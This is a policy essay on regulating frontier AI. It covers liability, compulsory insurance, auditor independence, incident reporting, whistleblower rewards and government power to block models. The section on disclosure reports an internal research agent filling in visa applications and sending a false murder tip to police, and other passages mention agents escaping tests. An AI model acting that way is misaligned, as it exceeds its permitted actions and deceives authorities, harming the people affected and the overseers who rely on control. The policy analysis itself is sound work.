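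Weil would base damages on what the company should have thought the risk was, so it couldn't escape them by recording a lower estimate. The company might still decide not to study the risk. Courts could discourage this by awarding more when a company had avoided studying it.

Weil thinks the main advantage of liability is that the government doesn't have to know how to make AI safe. Companies have most of the expertise, and if they aren't confident in a model, they can wait to release it. He doesn't object to adding detailed safety rules, provided the law states that following them doesn't protect a company from lawsuits. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, criticizes some opponents of regulation for now presenting liability as a replacement for it. Their argument is weak when applied to catastrophes, because Weil's method depends on a smaller accident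 happening first.

### Compulsory insurance

An insurer could charge a careless developer more before anything goes wrong. To set the price, it would have to inspect the developer's safeguards, and it would lose its own money if it inspected them badly.

Insurance policies are too small to cover the worst cases. Weil understands that they currently reach a maximum of about $10 billion, roughly the value regulators put on 1,000 lives. In the trillion-dollar example, the fair price of $10 billion in cover would be $100 million. Halving the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5% would cut that premium by $50 million, but only if the insurer noticed the change. Insurers have little experience to help them tell those two risks apart, and doctors' premiums show that they don't always try to distinguish between customers.

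A company could meet a duty to insure by buying a policy that excluded cyberattacks or biological weapons. It could also own the insurer, though this isn't always a way to avoid the duty. The University of Michigan insured itself and had a strong reason to prevent injuries.

In the American nuclear industry, each operator must insure its own sites, and after a large accident all of them contribute to a shared fund of about $16 billion. The law caps liability at roughly that amount, so any further compensation would depend on Congress. Pooling gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, but it doesn't make the operator that caused the accident pay a larger share. For AI, compulsory insurance would probably help most with ordinary harms, such as an agent damaging a customer's systems.

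### Who chooses the auditor?

On 29 September 2026, the heads or representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism.

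Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that the White House later gave developers until 31 December to hire their auditors. A company could meet that deadline by choosing an undemanding auditor and asking it to check whether the controls exist but not whether the model is dangerous. The board committee would then have a reassuring report to show an investigator.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat reduced pollution by changing how auditors were chosen, paid and checked. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 plants. For about half of them, selected at random, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to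 report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. This is unusually good evidence because the researchers randomized the plants and measured the harm itself.

Auditing AI would be harder than auditing pollution, because nobody can repeat a measurement of the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe the way a second inspector can measure smoke from the same chimney. Someone checking the auditors' work could still verify narrower facts, such as whether the monitors were switched on.

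A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn would have let AI developers choose their own auditors. Politico obtained the confidential draft, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account. Developers could pay their auditors as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. But an auditor that wants to work for the same developer next year has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is guaranteed. Auditors could also certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*).

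An evaluator in a weak position can partly make up for it if it has the power to publish, because a company that ignores its warning must then explain itself in public. METR can publish its risk analysis from its placement inside Anthropic, subject to redactions. But publication only works if someone reacts to it. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says outside tests could become "a checkbox exercise" without measurement standards, a duty to fix what the testers find, and clear responsibility for making the fixes.

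Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed creating an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed it in July and compared it with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. Elon Musk suggested that rival companies, including Chinese ones, should test each other's models. Rivals would look hard for faults, but they might exaggerate what they found and would learn a lot about each other's products.

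A developer that fears blame for a rival's accident has a selfish reason to want the rival to be safe. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded an institute that inspects and grades their plants. Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the institute worked because another accident anywhere could have closed the whole industry. AI developers may feel similar pressure. Kahn cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had privately rehearsed how to handle the backlash after an AI disaster.

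Members of the proposed AI body might write tests they all expect to pass. The nuclear institute also had the backing of a government regulator that could close a plant. The AI body would need similar backing, or a developer that failed its tests could leave.

### Getting bad news out

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal research agents had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Neither incident had much effect, but the governments involved learned of them only months later. Kahn reports that Anthropic itself seems to have discovered the incidents while searching old logs. The White House then ordered frontier developers to disclose any known incidents of this kind immediately and to help the organisations affected.

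The order can only reveal incidents a company knows about. A developer that wanted to comply only on paper could search its logs less often, or define an incident so narrowly that it had few to report. It could also send so many trivial reports that officials missed a serious one, as Power feared would happen with money-laundering reports.

Under a system modeled on aviation, AI developers would report failures to an agency that can't punish them, and a separate regulator would handle enforcement. A developer that reported a failure quickly might avoid a fine for it, but would still have to compensate anyone it hurt. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless or had ignored the same problem before. Developers should report more failures under this system than under one that uses their reports to punish them.

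Confidentiality is more difficult. Removing a pilot's name from a NASA report protects the pilot's identity because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are only about half a dozen leading AI developers, so readers could often guess which company an anonymous report described. The agency might have to wait and combine several incidents into one warning, or tell only the other developers. Either approach would leave the public uninformed for a while, which is a real drawback when people may be at risk.

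Protected reporting also conflicts with Weil's proposal to make near-catastrophes very expensive, which would give companies a reason to hide them. One solution would be to protect reports about failures that injured nobody and reserve lawsuits for failures that injured someone. Most cases of an agent escaping a test would fall into the first group.

Employees are a check on companies that don't report. According to Duball, the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack and that the company ignored them. A House draft bill from June would have banned retaliation against whistleblowers (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Such a ban protects someone from being fired for emailing a concern, but it can't easily stop a manager from leaving them out of meetings, and a company can satisfy it with a hotline that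 employees don't trust.

Rewards for whistleblowers may do more. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 41% of the cases in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. For AI, a share of the fine would be worth little if fines stayed at SB 53's level, and it could tempt people to wait until after an accident, when fines are largest, to report.

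### Power to block a model

A government that can stop a release doesn't have to rely on the company's financial incentives. This matters most for harms that no company could pay for and no insurer would cover. By December 2026, three serious bills that would create this power were before Congress or in draft, alongside weaker proposals from the White House and industry. The descriptions of the bills below come from Hashim, Irwin and Ford, and the account of the November plan comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

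| Proposal | Main mechanism | Who checks the model | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary controls and audits | An auditor that the company hires | Only the company |
| Industry standards body | Shared tests before release | A body that developers would create | Undecided |
| Amodei's November plan | Mandatory risk assessments, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | The government, which could block risky training |
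| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | The government |
| MONITOR Act | A licence for each advanced model | Independent organisations | The government, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards and liability for developers | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would also let a federal agency limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of AI development. Its sponsors are two Democrats and a Republican. Sara Jacobs, one of the Democrats, wants a law under which "Americans’ safety never depends on a company’s promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,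 2026). The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. At the recent pace, developers could release several generations of models in that time.

How well a power to block releases works depends on the people who use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a framework under which a federal centre must evaluate each model but can't block it. If the centre misses a deadline, the developer may release the model. A developer could therefore comply by submitting a huge file late on a Friday and waiting for the deadline to pass. The institute noted that because there are only about five leading developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

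Developers could weaken even a full licensing system. They might call a new model a minor update, submit a version without having specialists spend a month drawing out its abilities, or keep the most dangerous models for internal use. The SAFE AI Act covers the last case by having evaluators test models before internal use too.

Officials also want to avoid blame. If a regulator approves a model that causes a disaster, it will face an inquiry. If it delays a model that would have helped to cure a disease, the patients will probably never know. Licensing could therefore lead regulators to practice something like defensive medicine, requesting more documents to make their decisions easier to justify. An understaffed regulator might instead approve any model submitted with the right paperwork.

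Government approval could also give a developer a better defence than anything it could write itself. After an accident, the developer would tell the jury that the government had examined the model and allowed it. Judges sometimes conclude that a regulatory system replaces the right to sue, so Weil wants any licensing law to state explicitly that it does not. Otherwise a licence could weaken liability, as the Illinois bill would have.

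Even so, a power to block is the only option here that can work before the first serious accident without the developer's cooperation. It seems worth having for a small number of extreme dangers, where delaying a useful product for a few months is a minor loss by comparison.

### Do developers' proposals protect developers?

Anthropic's draft bill would have made this power very hard to use. The Commerce Department could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Hashim, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's opinion or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would hurt the developer, its users and the public, but the draft didn't require it to consider the harm from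 not blocking it.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53, without letting the department set its own safety standards. Hashim thought it protected Anthropic's business at the expense of safety, although he praised its provisions on company security, models that escape control and automated research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company promised to revise the draft.

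Critics usually accuse large companies that ask for regulation of wanting to burden smaller rivals. If outside evaluation costs $20 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $40 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $200 million. Most current proposals avoid the worst of this by applying only to the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, set requirements that varied with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

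A developer can also protect itself by supporting a mild federal law that replaces stricter state laws. The House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws on developing AI models for three years while relying on voluntary federal standards, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act in September, when it still overrode state laws. None of the three bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate to leave those laws in place and to have the government, not AI companies, set the standards.

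Competition law limits what rival companies may agree among themselves, so developers that want to slow down together may need an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, quoted by Marcus, objected that they were asking for one "as a reward" for warning about their own products. An agreement to delay dangerous models could reduce harm, but it could also let the companies keep prices high and newcomers out. They would be less likely to use it that way if a public authority approved each agreement and could end it.

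Amodei's November plan was much tougher than the draft Anthropic had circulated a few weeks earlier, since it would let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, still called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The proposed wait would hold back whichever company was about to use a much stronger model in its own research, which could well be Anthropic. But it would also give the leading companies some assurance that a rival wouldn't suddenly overtake them. Sacks may be right that the plan would suit Anthropic, but it could still make a catastrophe less likely.
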